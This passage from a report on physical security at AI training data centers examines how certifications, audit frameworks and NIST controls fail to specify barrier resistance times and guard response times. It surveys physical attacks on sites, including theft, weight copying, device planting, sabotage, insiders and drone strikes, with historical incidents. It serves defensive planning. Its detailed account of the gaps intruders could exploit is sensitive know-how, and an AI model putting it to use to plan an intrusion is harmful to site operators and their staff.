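### A clause that ties guards to barriers

TÜV NORD's criterion for guards comes closest to a system requirement. At Level 3, trained guards who know the property must be stationed close to the data center and be able to investigate an alarm promptly. The catalog states that their "permissible reaction time until arrival on site is determined by the existing protective measures".

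The criterion seems to allow guards to be farther from a site with strong barriers than from one with weak barriers, but it doesn't specify whether "protective measures" means tested resistance times, or whether timing starts at the first blow or at the alarm. "On site" could mean at the gate, which on a large campus may be several minutes from the hall. The guards' task is to investigate, so a guard with orders to observe and call the police might satisfy the criterion without being able to stop anyone.

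TÜV NORD cautions that the exact interpretation of its levels comes from dialogue with the company. A strict assessor could therefore ask for a calculation comparing the delay left after detection with the guards' arrival time, while a lenient one could accept a contract with a nearby security firm. The clause disproves the broad claim that data center criteria never connect barriers with response, but not the narrower claim that none of them requires the operator to show that responders arrive within the delay left after detection. Verifying the narrower claim for EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 still requires checking the clauses on alarm monitoring, intrusion and class boundaries in the full texts.

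Level 4 omits the sentence about reaction time. It requires guards to be on the premises, which would include guards in a distant gatehouse. The site must also remain ready to receive new alarms while the guards investigate another one, which helps if one intruder sets off an alarm at the far end of the site to draw them away.

### What a class or level reveals about minutes

A buyer who sees a TSI Level 3 certificate can reasonably conclude that an intruder coming from a public area meets either one RC3 border or two monitored RC2 borders before reaching the IT zone. The certificate doesn't show which arrangement the site has, and this can affect whether the guards arrive in time. The table below assumes five minutes for the RC3 border and three for each RC2 border, and excludes the time spent walking between borders.

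| Border of the IT zone | Delay left if the alarm comes at the first blow | Delay left if the alarm comes when the first border gives way |
|---|---|---|
| One RC3 border | 5 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Two RC2 borders | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Monitoring that "can detect a crossing" satisfies the Level 3 criterion, so the right-hand column may well describe a certified site. In that column, the two RC2 borders give responders three minutes and the single RC3 border gives them none. This comparison holds only for an intruder with the light tools used in the RC2 test. Someone with the heavier RC3 tools could get through both RC2 borders in much less than six minutes, while the RC3 border would still hold for five.

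The RC requirement also applies only to borders with the public. Where the IT zone adjoins the operator's own offices or another tenant's area in a shared building, TÜV NORD asks for "intrusion resistant properties" but names no class for that wall, provided that the zone as a whole has the required quality on all sides. A developer who rents one hall for a training cluster should find out what separates it from the neighboring tenant, whose staff and visitors are already past the fence and the front door.

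The number on an EN 50600 certificate may be unrelated to protection against intruders. TÜV NORD's Levels 2 to 4 correspond to the standard's availability classes 2 to 4, which grade how well the site keeps running. Protection classes apply to individual rooms and can be found in the security concept. TÜV NORD designed its criteria for the ISO/IEC 22237 certificate to confirm at least three protection classes against unauthorized access, so that certificate doesn't show that the site has a class 4 area.

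TÜV NORD marks a subject area as "extended" on a TSI certificate if the site meets all the requirements of the next level up in that area. A Level 3 site with "extended" beside security systems therefore meets the Level 4 criteria for guards and outdoor monitoring. The TIA registry doesn't show this kind of detail because it gives only a single overall rating. But TÜV NORD's proof-of-concept certificate for modular data centers requires the prototype to meet only 60% of the relevant criteria, so a buyer can't assume that it meets those for burglar resistance.

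What a certificate shows about a wall also depends on the edition it was issued under. The 2016 edition of EN 50600-2-5 cited EN 1627 directly, while a certificate issued under the 2021 edition depends on what EN 50600-2-1 requires of the wall. CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026), a new draft of the general part of the series, could also change how owners carry out the risk analysis that determines the protection classes.

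## Reading security audits and control catalogues for physical protection

A cloud customer is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from its provider than a TIA or EN 50600 certificate. These audits mainly cover information security, with physical security as one topic among many. Providers that handle card payments may also have a PCI DSS assessment, and those that sell cloud services to the US government may have a FedRAMP authorization. None of these four specifies how many minutes a door must resist forced entry, though C5, a German cloud audit, apparently does.

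### Four audits that customers often see

| Audit | Who sets the criteria | Physical requirements | What the auditor examines | What a customer can usually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | AICPA, the US accountants' institute | Only authorized people may enter facilities such as data centers | The company's own controls, such as badge records and access reviews | A report listing the tests and any exceptions |
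| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Fourteen physical controls, including perimeters, entry and monitoring | The risk assessment, the controls chosen and samples of evidence | A short certificate |
| PCI DSS | A council founded by the payment card companies | Control and monitor entry to places that hold card data | Documents, interviews, entry points and records | A summary attestation |
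| FedRAMP | A US government program that uses NIST's controls | The physical and environmental (PE) controls | The security plan, interviews and tests | The authorization status; federal agencies can request more |

The main physical criterion for SOC 2 reports, the AICPA's CC6.4, is a single sentence, and each company writes its own controls to meet it. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of months. The criteria don't require a delay rating, but a report can contain one if the operator includes it in a control, such as "every hall door has a C5 rating under LPS 1175", which the auditor can then check.

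The reader should check an audit report's scope first. A cloud company that rents its data halls can leave the landlord's controls out of its report and refer readers to the landlord's report. An AI developer's report may likewise leave out the cloud company's controls, so a customer could need all three reports to find out who guards the building.

An organization seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification chooses its controls after a risk assessment and must justify leaving out any of the standard's fourteen physical controls. The certificate shows that an auditor found a working process for managing risk. An operator that has accepted the risk of forced entry can hold the same certificate as one whose doors resist forced entry for ten minutes. A buyer should ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls and is more informative than the certificate.

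Requirement 9 of PCI DSS is more specific than the SOC 2 criterion. The company must monitor entry to sensitive areas with cameras, access control or both, keep those records for at least three months, and revoke a departing employee's access immediately. But the standard protects payment card data, so a data hall used only to train models is probably outside the assessment, even if the company that owns it is compliant.

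**FedRAMP.** An independent assessor checks a cloud service against a set of NIST controls. FedRAMP sets some details of those controls, such as how often staff must review entry logs. The authorization covers a defined cloud service, so it may not cover a training cluster that the same provider runs for its own research.

### What checklist audits do well

An unrevoked badge lets an intruder through the strongest door in a second or two, usually without an alarm. A delay rating doesn't address this risk, but an auditor can easily find such badges by comparing a list of former employees with the list of active badges. Even checking a sample works fairly well. If 10 of 200 former employees still have working badges, a random sample of 25 has about a 75% chance of including at least one.

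Checklists also make sites easier to compare, at least where the standard fixes the items. PCI DSS assessors all look for three months of records, for example, but SOC 2 auditors may test quite different controls from one site to the next.

There is also a commercial argument for checklists. TechRadar's *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes*, an opinion article, warns that without an assessment framework, developers can cut physical security to save money or time without anyone being alerted. If a checklist calls for a camera and the site lacks one, someone at least has to explain the omission. The article considers new AI sites, most of them private, the most exposed.

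A clean audit doesn't show the time margin. An auditor may find every former employee's badge revoked, every visitor signed in and every camera recording, and still not know whether guards would reach the hall in time to stop an intruder.

### The blanks in NIST SP 800-53

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its PE family runs from PE-1 to PE-23, with one number withdrawn. Many of these controls cover fire, water, power and lighting. PE-3, on physical access control, and PE-6, on monitoring, matter most for protection against intruders. A number in parentheses, as in PE-3(7), marks an enhancement, which is an optional addition to a control.

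Many controls contain organization-defined parameters, which are blanks that each organization fills in. PE-3, for example, requires an inventory of access devices but lets the organization specify which devices and how often. One site may write "all keys and badges" and "every month", and another "master keys" and "every two years". Both can pass, because the assessor checks each site against its own values unless a program such as FedRAMP has set them. Comparing two assessments therefore requires seeing the values each site used.

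| Control | Subject | What the organization fills in | Could it hold a delay or response time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3 | Entry and exit points | Places, access control devices, frequencies | Delay, if the site names a rated door as the device |
| PE-3(3) | Guards around the clock | Which access points they control | No |
| PE-3(7) | Physical barriers | Nothing | No |
| PE-3(8) | Vestibules | Where they go | No |
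| PE-6 | Monitoring of physical access | When to review the entry logs | No |
| PE-6(1) | Alarms and surveillance | Nothing | No |
| PE-6(2) | Automated recognition and response | Types of intrusion, response actions, mechanisms | Response, with careful wording |
| PE-6(3) | Video | Areas, frequency of review, how long to keep recordings | No |

**Access control and guards.** PE-3 requires the organization to verify each person's authorization before letting them in, to keep entry logs, and to control entry with devices, guards or both. The organization could fill in the device blank with "doors rated C5 under LPS 1175". That would set a delay for the door but not for the wall beside it, because the blank applies only to entry and exit points. PE-3 has another usable blank for controls in public areas, where NIST mentions barriers that keep people out of non-public areas.

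The organization also decides what kind of guard it needs, and NIST's examples include administrative staff. An analyst calculating response shouldn't assume that a receptionist who can check badges can also stop a burglar. PE-3(3) requires guards at chosen access points at all hours. NIST says this makes a response faster but doesn't give a response time.

PE-3(7) is one sentence: "Limit access using physical barriers." NIST's examples are bollards, concrete slabs, jersey walls (the concrete dividers used on highways) and hydraulic vehicle barriers. All of these stop or slow vehicles, but a person on foot can walk around most of them. A site could meet PE-3(7) with a row of bollards in front of an ordinary office door.

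PE-3(8) covers vestibules (mantraps). NIST notes that they can also hold someone while staff verify that person's authorization. The only parameter an organization has to fill in is the location, so a vestibule built of thin glass would comply.

**Alarms and response.** PE-6 requires the organization to monitor physical access to "detect and respond to physical security incidents". This covers both halves of the time margin but sets no value for either. PE-6(1) adds intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment. NIST's explanation doesn't settle when detection happens. It describes alarms that alert staff when someone attempts unauthorized access, but also alarms that trigger a response once other protections have been "compromised or breached". In the DoD example, responders who need five minutes arrive a minute early if the alarm is triggered by the attempt on the inner door, but two minutes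 late if it is triggered only once the door is breached.

Video provides even weaker detection. PE-6(3) requires sites to record video and review it later, but NIST states that live monitoring is not required, so a site can comply and still not learn of a break-in until the next morning.

PE-6(2) comes closest to setting a response time. A site could write that the system will recognize "any blow to a hall door" and initiate "a response that puts two guards at that door within four minutes", using "the alarm panel and guard radios". But the control only requires the site to "initiate" the response, and NIST's examples of response actions are notifying staff or the police, so an assessor might pass the site as soon as the radio message goes out. The site would have to state separately that the four minutes end when the guards are in position, and prove with a drill that they can get there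 in time.

The few blanks for time periods in the PE family cover how long to keep visitor records and video, and how quickly to fix defects found in fire inspections. Elsewhere, the catalog does contain timed performance requirements. CP-10(4), on recovery after a failure, requires the organization to state a period within which it can restore system components, and NIST links the broader recovery control to the organization's recovery time objectives. A similar blank for guards would therefore fit the catalog's format. Release 5.2.0, which NIST issued in August 2025, didn't add one, and its new controls and enhancements concern system acquisition and integrity.

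An organization can also test its defenses directly through facility penetration testing, in which testers try to get past a site's physical controls. NIST moved this testing from PE-3(6) to CA-8, the control on penetration tests. Such a test could measure how quickly guards respond, but it doesn't show how long a door would resist attack if the tester gets in by talking his way past reception.

The controls an assessor checks depend on the baseline, a preselected set of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. Open Security Architecture, a public reference site, lists PE-3(1), which adds access checks at the rooms holding the equipment, in the High baseline. But none of NIST's three baselines includes the enhancements for physical barriers, vestibules, round-the-clock guards or automated response. An organization has to add those itself, so a report that a site "meets the NIST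 High baseline" doesn't show that the site has any of them.

### Ten minutes in Germany's C5

C5 is a set of minimum requirements for secure cloud computing that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published in 2016, according to BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*. Independent auditors attest to whether a provider meets the requirements. Criterion PS-03 covers the outer shell of buildings. *C5 (Germany) PS-03*, a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, describes it as requiring external doors, windows, walls and locks that withstand a burglary attempt for at least ten minutes.

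If the summary is accurate, PS-03 is a component performance requirement and an exception to the claim that data center criteria omit resistance times. It also covers walls, unlike the device blank in PE-3. But the summary doesn't specify tools, and resisting a crowbar for ten minutes takes a much weaker barrier than resisting a cordless grinder for the same time. A buyer should look for a tool set or an EN 1627 class in the official text, BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing* (2020).

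In the summary, the shell also detects intrusion, and the usefulness of the ten minutes still depends on when it does. Suppose the outer door in the DoD example held for ten minutes instead of one and a half, and the response took eleven. An alarm at the first blow would leave 16 minutes of delay, so the responders would arrive with five minutes to spare. If the alarm came only when the door gave way, they would be five minutes late, as before.

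A C5 attestation may not cover the building. Coalfire's *C5:2025 community draft*, a blog post by an audit firm, explains that the attestation focuses on cloud-hosted environments and that a provider can extend it to the physical security of data centers. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that BSI has replaced the 2020 catalog with C5:2026. The new version has 168 criteria and applies to audits that begin on or after June 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue C5:2026*. Buyers should check whether the new PS-03 keeps the ten minutes.

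Providers often use crosswalks, tables that match the controls in one framework with those in another, to avoid repeating audit work. The Art of Service calculates that a provider meeting the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrix already has evidence for 95 of 121 C5 controls. Open Security Architecture's *PE-03 Physical Access Control* matches PE-3 with four controls in ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001. Matched controls usually cover the same subject, but they may not be equally strict. Evidence that a door is locked and monitored may count toward several frameworks, but it doesn't show that the door would resist forced entry for ten minutes.

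### Ontario's standard, clause by clause

Some government standards for data centers are free to read. The Government of Ontario's *Physical Security Requirements for Data Centres* (2015), or GO-ITS 25.18, covers sites that the province owns or leases and sites that vendors run for it. In the standard, "must" marks a mandatory requirement, while "should" allows exceptions if management approves them in writing and gives a reason.

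The standard divides a site into five zones, from public to high security. Server halls belong in a security zone, and a separate, more sensitive processing room may need a high security zone. Normally each zone lies inside the next less secure one, but a designer may skip one zone if the site's threat and risk assessment records this. Skipping a zone can remove a barrier from an intruder's path, along with the delay that barrier would have caused.

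| Clause in version 1.2 | Force | Form of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras at all exterior doors | Must | Feature |
| Security zone walls run from floor slab to ceiling slab | Must | Feature |
| Revoke lost visitor badges and their access immediately | Must | Feature |
| Fence at least 2.2 m high, at sites needing enhanced safeguards | Should | Feature |
| Security-grade hardware on exterior doors, for example level II in a federal police guide | Must | Feature, or component performance if the level depends on an attack test |
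| Fire-rated walls resist for at least 45 minutes in lower buildings | Should | Component performance |
| Security systems have emergency power for as long as basic building services run | Must | Component performance |
| High security zones have continuous monitoring "with immediate response" | Must | Component performance, with no measurable value |

The slab-to-slab wall is a useful feature requirement because an intruder could otherwise climb over a partition through the space above a suspended ceiling. An inspector can check this by lifting a ceiling tile. Checklist audits handle items like the badge clause well.

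"Immediate response" is much harder to audit. An operator might claim to comply because someone in the control room picks up a phone at once, even if the nearest guard is ten minutes away. The standard doesn't require guards, leaving that decision to the risk assessment. It describes a timely response to events seen on camera as essential but sets no time limit.

Security and high security zones must also have "robust, reliable high-effectiveness physical barriers", again with no test or delay time specified. As in the 2005 TIA table, the times given in minutes are fire ratings. The recommended replacement for hollow wooden interior doors has a 105-minute fire rating but no forced-entry rating.

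At sites that need enhanced safeguards, the strip of clear ground around the building widens from 10 to 45 meters, mainly to keep vehicles away. A person running at the speed in the DoD example would cross 45 meters in about 15 seconds, so the strip adds little delay for an intruder on foot, though it gives cameras a clearer view.

No clause in the sample is a system requirement. The nearest thing in the standard is a general principle that every site must use a threat and risk assessment and security testing to show that its safeguards are adequate and effective. A demanding assessor could read this as requiring a timed guard drill and a comparison of the response time with the barriers' delay, but another could accept a review of the drawings and a walk through the building, since the definition of security testing includes audits of design and construction.

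### A gap analysis for AI data centers

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines where existing standards do not fit the training of frontier models. Its analysis covers a data center with a single owner and a single tenant, used only for training, and is meant not to depend on any one hardware vendor. It compares how such a site works with the assumptions behind widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and three other NIST documents, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices.

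The Foundation for American Innovation's main finding is that the common standards were designed for other environments. They remain useful, but they don't treat model weights, checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) or training runs as assets with their own protection. The Foundation also finds that traffic between AI processors is too heavy for many ordinary monitoring tools, and that an attacker who takes over the management network could compromise a whole cluster. Limited choice among hardware vendors makes it harder for buyers to demand better security.

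On physical security, the report's executive summary argues that outside classified sites, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, the stray electromagnetic signals from equipment that a spy may be able to pick up and decode. NIST's catalog has a control for emanations, PE-19, but like the barrier enhancement, it is in none of the three baselines. The summary doesn't mention forced entry, resistance times or guards, and its section on "detection and response" concerns computer monitoring and the cost of lost computing time. The omissions probably reflect the choice of standards, since a survey of information security standards will mostly find gaps in information security.

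Until someone writes a standard for AI data centers, the report recommends starting from a proven set of controls, such as NIST's high-impact baseline, and adding an overlay, a document that tightens or extends the controls for one use. The SL5 overlay also builds on SP 800-53, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, analyzes security gaps in purpose-built AI infrastructure. Starting from a baseline saves a great deal of work, but the high-impact baseline leaves out PE-3(7). An overlay would have to add that control and then write in a tool set and a resistance time, because the control has no blank for either.

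## Choosing the attacks that a delay rating should cover

A usable requirement has to specify the intruder's task as well as a tool set and a number of minutes, because the task determines when the intrusion is over. The DoD example allows three minutes of work at the target, but an intruder who only wants to plug a small device into a socket needs a few seconds.

Six tasks cover most of what an attacker could want at a training site: stealing hardware, copying the weights, planting a device, damaging equipment, misusing existing access, and attacking from a distance. An attacker can try most of them either by force or in secret, and this choice often matters more than the task.

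### NPSA's two approaches

For forcible attacks, such as theft or terrorism, NPSA recommends that a site deter, detect and delay. The site should look well protected, so that attackers choose another target. If they come anyway, the site should detect them as early as possible, and its barriers should then delay them long enough for responders to intervene before any loss. With a delay rating, the site can judge whether its barriers would hold that long.

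For surreptitious attacks, such as espionage, NPSA recommends barriers, access control and detection. It reverses the order of the layers and puts them as close to the asset as possible. NPSA writes that this approach "focuses on detection and not delay", because the attackers measure success differently.

NPSA doesn't explain the difference, but it is easy to infer. A burglar has to leave before anyone arrives, so each minute of delay reduces the chance of success. A spy, who needs the visit to stay secret, can borrow a badge, pick a lock or come back next month, and no responder is on the way unless an alarm sounds. A door that resists a grinder for ten minutes adds nothing to the time margin if the intruder opens it with a key. Barriers still help against spies by leaving fewer ways in and making it harder to get through without leaving a trace, but the minutes in an LPS 1175 rating don't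 measure that.

The main limit on the case for delay ratings is that even a long rated delay doesn't show that a site can resist espionage. Rated barriers make forced entry harder, but the Foundation for American Innovation includes capable states and sophisticated insiders in its threat model for frontier training sites, and both have good reasons to stay hidden.

A commercial developer also can't cite the surreptitious approach in a contract as easily as LPS 1175. NPSA's full process for surreptitious threats is meant for people who look after classified government data, and NPSA shares further details only through its advisers and a restricted website.

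### How RAND sorts attacks and attackers

RAND (2024), a US research organization, studied how developers could protect model weights from theft. Its list of 38 types of attack includes seven that involve unauthorized physical access:

- getting directly to sensitive systems, whether by breaking in or by posing as staff
- leaving infected portable devices where employees will find them
- reaching company devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room
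- defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms
- breaking into specially protected hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover

A delay rating is most useful against an armed break-in or an intruder who forces a door to reach a system. Rated barriers could also slow soldiers, but a site is unlikely to have responders who can stop them. RAND gives the example of a military attack in Myanmar, where armed soldiers broke into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup.

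RAND also grades attackers by their resources and skills, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection a developer needs against each grade. The name "SL5" comes from this study, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for that level.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main physical measures protecting the weights |
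|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Those of an ordinary cloud data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | More guarding, a log of all access, no personal or other devices near the equipment |
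| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Much more guarding, supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections |

RAND's overview of these levels includes no resistance or response times. "More guarding" has the same weakness as the staffing row in the 2005 TIA table. But from SL3 upward, RAND recommends penetration tests of the site's physical security, and an operator could use those tests to time the guards.

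The study covers only the theft of weights, so a site that follows it still has to plan separately for burglars and saboteurs. RAND also warns that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but gave very different estimates of how feasible physical attacks are.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that run trained models. The design relies on strict partitioning and one-way data links. RAND lists restricted physical access, limited connectivity and fixed software as operating constraints that make such sites unsuitable for general use. Restricting entry reduces the number of potential insiders and makes an unexpected person near the racks easier to notice, but it doesn't increase the time an attacker with a saw needs to break in. Restricting entry would probably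 be harder at a training cluster, where technicians regularly replace failed parts.

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its 2026 report argues that developers can build these inference sites now with proven technology. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, also proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

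### Stealing hardware

Hardware theft is the best fit for a delay rating. A thief must get away with the equipment to succeed, so delay is useful on the way in, at the racks and on the way out.

On October 2, 2007, at least two masked intruders cut through reinforced walls with a power saw at a Chicago data center run by the hosting company C I Host. They attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers, according to a company letter and police statements quoted by Data Center Knowledge. It was the fourth break-in there since 2005. The robbers also swiped a worker's badge, entered his PIN and forced him to scan his fingerprint at the data center door, according to IT Business' *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*.

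A wall with a delay rating could have helped in Chicago if a sensor had reported the first cut and responders had been close enough. A stronger door to the data center would not have helped, because the robbers had everything they needed to open it. A better defense at the door is to prevent anyone on site from opening it alone at night, for example by requiring a control room elsewhere to release the lock.

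IT Business also describes a 2005 break-in at the same site, when an intruder cut through a wall, which may have taken seven hours. Seven hours is 21 times the longest rating in LPS 1175. Apparently nobody noticed in time to stop the intruder, so a vibration sensor on that wall might have helped more than a stronger wall.

In December 2007, three to five men dressed as police arrived at a Verizon Business data center in London's King's Cross at about 9 p.m., claimed to be investigating reports of people on the roof, and tied up the staff, according to The Register (2007). The real police got a call just after 10 p.m. Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007) notes that the building had uniformed guards and that press reports put the loss at more than $4 million. A timed barrier at the entrance would have made no difference, because the staff let the men in.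 An inner door that the staff could not open, together with a hidden panic button, might have worked. If someone had pressed the button when the men arrived, it would have alerted responders about an hour before the police got their call.

In 2011, thieves used a van as a battering ram to break into an unstaffed Vodafone telephone exchange in Basingstoke, England. They took networking equipment and cut off voice, text and mobile internet services over a wide area, as IEEE Spectrum reported. A barrier that stopped the van could have helped, but an LPS 1175 rating would not show that a barrier can do this, because the test excludes vehicle impact. An operator of an unstaffed training site would need a vehicle barrier with its own impact rating as well as rated doors.

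Some thieves steal goods in transit and never come to the site. According to Fortune (2026), a truck carrying about $15 million worth of semiconductors and Apple products disappeared in Nevada in July 2025, and the authorities found its empty trailer two weeks later, about 280 miles away in California. A requirement for the building can't cover goods in transit, so a contract should specify where the site's responsibility for a delivery begins.

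### Copying the weights

A thief copying weights succeeds once a usable copy is beyond the developer's reach. Stopping the thief after that may lead to an arrest, but it doesn't recover the copy.

How the weights leave the site determines how long responders have. If the intruder copies them to a portable drive, responders have until the drive leaves the site to catch the intruder. NPSA warns that people could pass material out of a secure area through small ducts and recommends covering the ducts with mesh. If the intruder sends the weights over a network, responders have to arrive, or someone has to cut the connection, before the transfer finishes.

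The two-terabyte model from the first section would take these times to send:

| Speed of the connection | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |

A limit on outgoing data therefore also delays an attacker, and can do so for much longer than any door. It also works against insiders and hackers, who don't have to break through a door. RAND includes hardware-enforced output limits at SL4, but its experts disagreed sharply about them. Some considered the limits very useful and little burden, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work. As with a door, the delay helps responders only if something raises an alarm before the theft is complete.

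Encryption can make a stolen drive useless. But RAND cautions that encryption alone doesn't protect data from someone with physical access, who can install a device that captures the key when a legitimate user next logs in.

### Planting a device

A person who plants a device succeeds when it is in place and undetected. The work at the target can take seconds. RAND mentions a USB cable that costs about $180 and has a hidden chip that allows remote control of a computer.

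Barriers could give responders enough time to catch an intruder who breaks in to plant a device. If they arrive too late, the alarm is still useful because staff then know to search for anything the intruder left behind. An operator that only counts missing servers after a burglary might overlook a device the burglars added. The emergency plan should therefore require a full sweep after any forced entry, even if nothing is missing.

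The more likely intruder enters without force. RAND describes attackers who posed as night janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, devices that record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A delay-rated barrier would not have helped, because janitors have a reason to be in the building. Escorts, inspections and a ban on personal devices are better defenses against this attack.

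### Damaging equipment

A saboteur succeeds as soon as the damage is bad enough, without needing to escape. Delay is therefore useful only before the intruder reaches the equipment, unless one person would need a long time to do serious harm. Smashing racks one by one takes a while, for example, so stopping the intruder a minute sooner saves some of them.

The most exposed equipment is often outdoors. Suppose a transformer stands 600 feet inside the fence in the DoD example. The intruder reaches it in little more than a minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the first touch of the fence, responders who need five minutes arrive almost four minutes after the intruder reaches the transformer. A rated door on the server hall wouldn't delay this intruder. The transformer needs its own rated enclosure, or the site needs a spare.

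Spare capacity can protect some operators better than delaying an attacker can. A professor quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) said that Amazon generally sets up its cloud services so that losing a single data center is relatively unimportant. A developer may have no second cluster of the same size to take over a training run, so it has a stronger reason to pay to delay attacks on its power and cooling equipment.

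### Misusing access

An insider with a valid badge is not delayed on the permitted route, however highly the doors are rated. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and Nevo calls for hardware that stays secure even against people with legitimate physical access. NPSA's advice to put barriers, access control and detection close to the asset also helps against insiders, because the site can then check employees again at the racks.

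*Verizon Colo Theft in Denmark* (Data Center Knowledge, 2007) reports that in December 2007 a former customer entered Verizon's space in a Danish data center and removed equipment that creditors had seized from the customer. If the customer's old badge still worked, an ordinary audit could have prevented this by checking for unrevoked badges, but a delay-rated barrier could not have.

Delay matters again when insiders try to go beyond the zone they are allowed to enter. Suppose a technician who may enter the building but not the hall attacks the inner door in the DoD example. The fence and the outer door do not delay this attack. The technician needs six minutes to get through the door and finish the work at the target, so if the alarm sounds at the first blow, responders who need five minutes arrive with one minute to spare. If the technician only wants to smash something just behind the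 door, the responders arrive two minutes too late. A delay requirement should therefore include at least one path that starts inside the building.

Outsiders can also have inside knowledge. C I Host's lawyer said the Chicago robbers were probably familiar with the building's layout and the company's operations (Miller, 2007, *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*). Anyone estimating delay should assume that the intruder knows the route. NPSA advises operators to keep sensitive design information off public planning websites.

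### Attacking from a distance

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power disruption and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, and expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Chan points out that AWS's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles.

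In October 2026, a drone attack caused a fire at a data center in Sasovo, Russia, owned by the internet company Yandex. Yandex wrote on its status page that the site had stopped working completely, according to Lupa.cz's *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*. The site reportedly housed two supercomputers that Yandex had used to train AI models, including its language model YandexGPT. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Yandex did not disclose whether these supercomputers were damaged. The data center shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry, and the intended target is unclear, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

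A delay-rated barrier would not have helped in either case, because the attack was over on impact and there was no intruder to interrupt. An owner can reduce this risk by choosing a site away from likely military targets, spreading computing over several sites or building underground. A delay-rated barrier also would not help against someone who shoots at a transformer from outside the fence, although a solid screen could stop the bullets.

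Eavesdropping on stray signals from outside the building is another attack from a distance. According to RAND, many experts think the signals carry too little data for an attacker to extract all of a model's weights this way, but the attacker might obtain a key that unlocks them. Shielding reduces that risk, and a delay rating doesn't apply to it.

### What the incidents can support

Of the thefts from buildings, Basingstoke and the entry through the walls in Chicago are the clearest cases for a timed barrier. In both, the barrier would have helped only if an alarm had gone off early and responders had been close enough to arrive before the thieves broke through. The thieves at King's Cross got in by impersonation, and those in Chicago used coercion to get the inner door opened.

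These few cases can't show how often delay would matter at a training site. The burglaries are old, the thieves took equipment rather than model weights, and details vary between accounts. For example, police put the Chicago loss at $15,000, while a C I Host representative estimated that the equipment would cost $50,000 to $100,000 new. Successful secret attacks are also less likely to become public, as RAND notes about operations by states, so a list of known incidents probably makes delay look more useful than it is.

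A delay requirement for a training site should cover forcible theft, forcible sabotage and forcible attempts to reach the weights or plant a device. The table applies to attackers whom the available responders could stop.

| Task | Delay decisive | Delay helpful | Delay irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing hardware | Thieves break in, and an early alarm leaves responders enough time | Barriers slow the thieves as they carry equipment out | Staff let the thieves in, or the theft happens in transit |
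| Copying weights | Responders arrive before the intruder reaches a system that can read the weights | The copy is still on a drive inside the site, or a transfer is unfinished | A usable copy has already left |
| Planting a device | Responders stop a forced entry before the intruder reaches the equipment | A slow, noisy entry makes an alarm and a search more likely | The intruder enters unnoticed or under a pretext |
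| Damaging equipment | One blow is enough, but responders arrive before the intruder reaches the target | Serious damage takes time, so an earlier arrival saves some equipment | The intruder has already done the damage |
| Misusing access | An insider has to force a door beyond the permitted zone, and responders arrive in time | Locked racks slow an insider who is already in the hall | A valid badge opens every door on the way, and nothing raises an alarm |
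| Attacking from a distance | Never | Never | Always, because there is no intruder to hold up |

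## Measuring delay and response at a training site

Once the owner has decided which attacks to defend against, an assessor can measure how well a real site would withstand them. The assessor needs to know how long the barriers on each route would hold and how long responders take to get into position.

### Surveying the routes to each asset

The IAEA calls this kind of survey path analysis. A path is the series of steps an intruder would take to reach a target, in order, with the place where each step happens. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a chapter from a Sandia National Laboratories course on nuclear security, explains how to draw the paths. Applied to a training site, the survey has five steps:

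1. Mark the assets on the site plan. These include the server halls, any room where staff keep drives or backups, and the transformers and cooling plant. Assets in different places need separate diagrams, because the routes to them differ.
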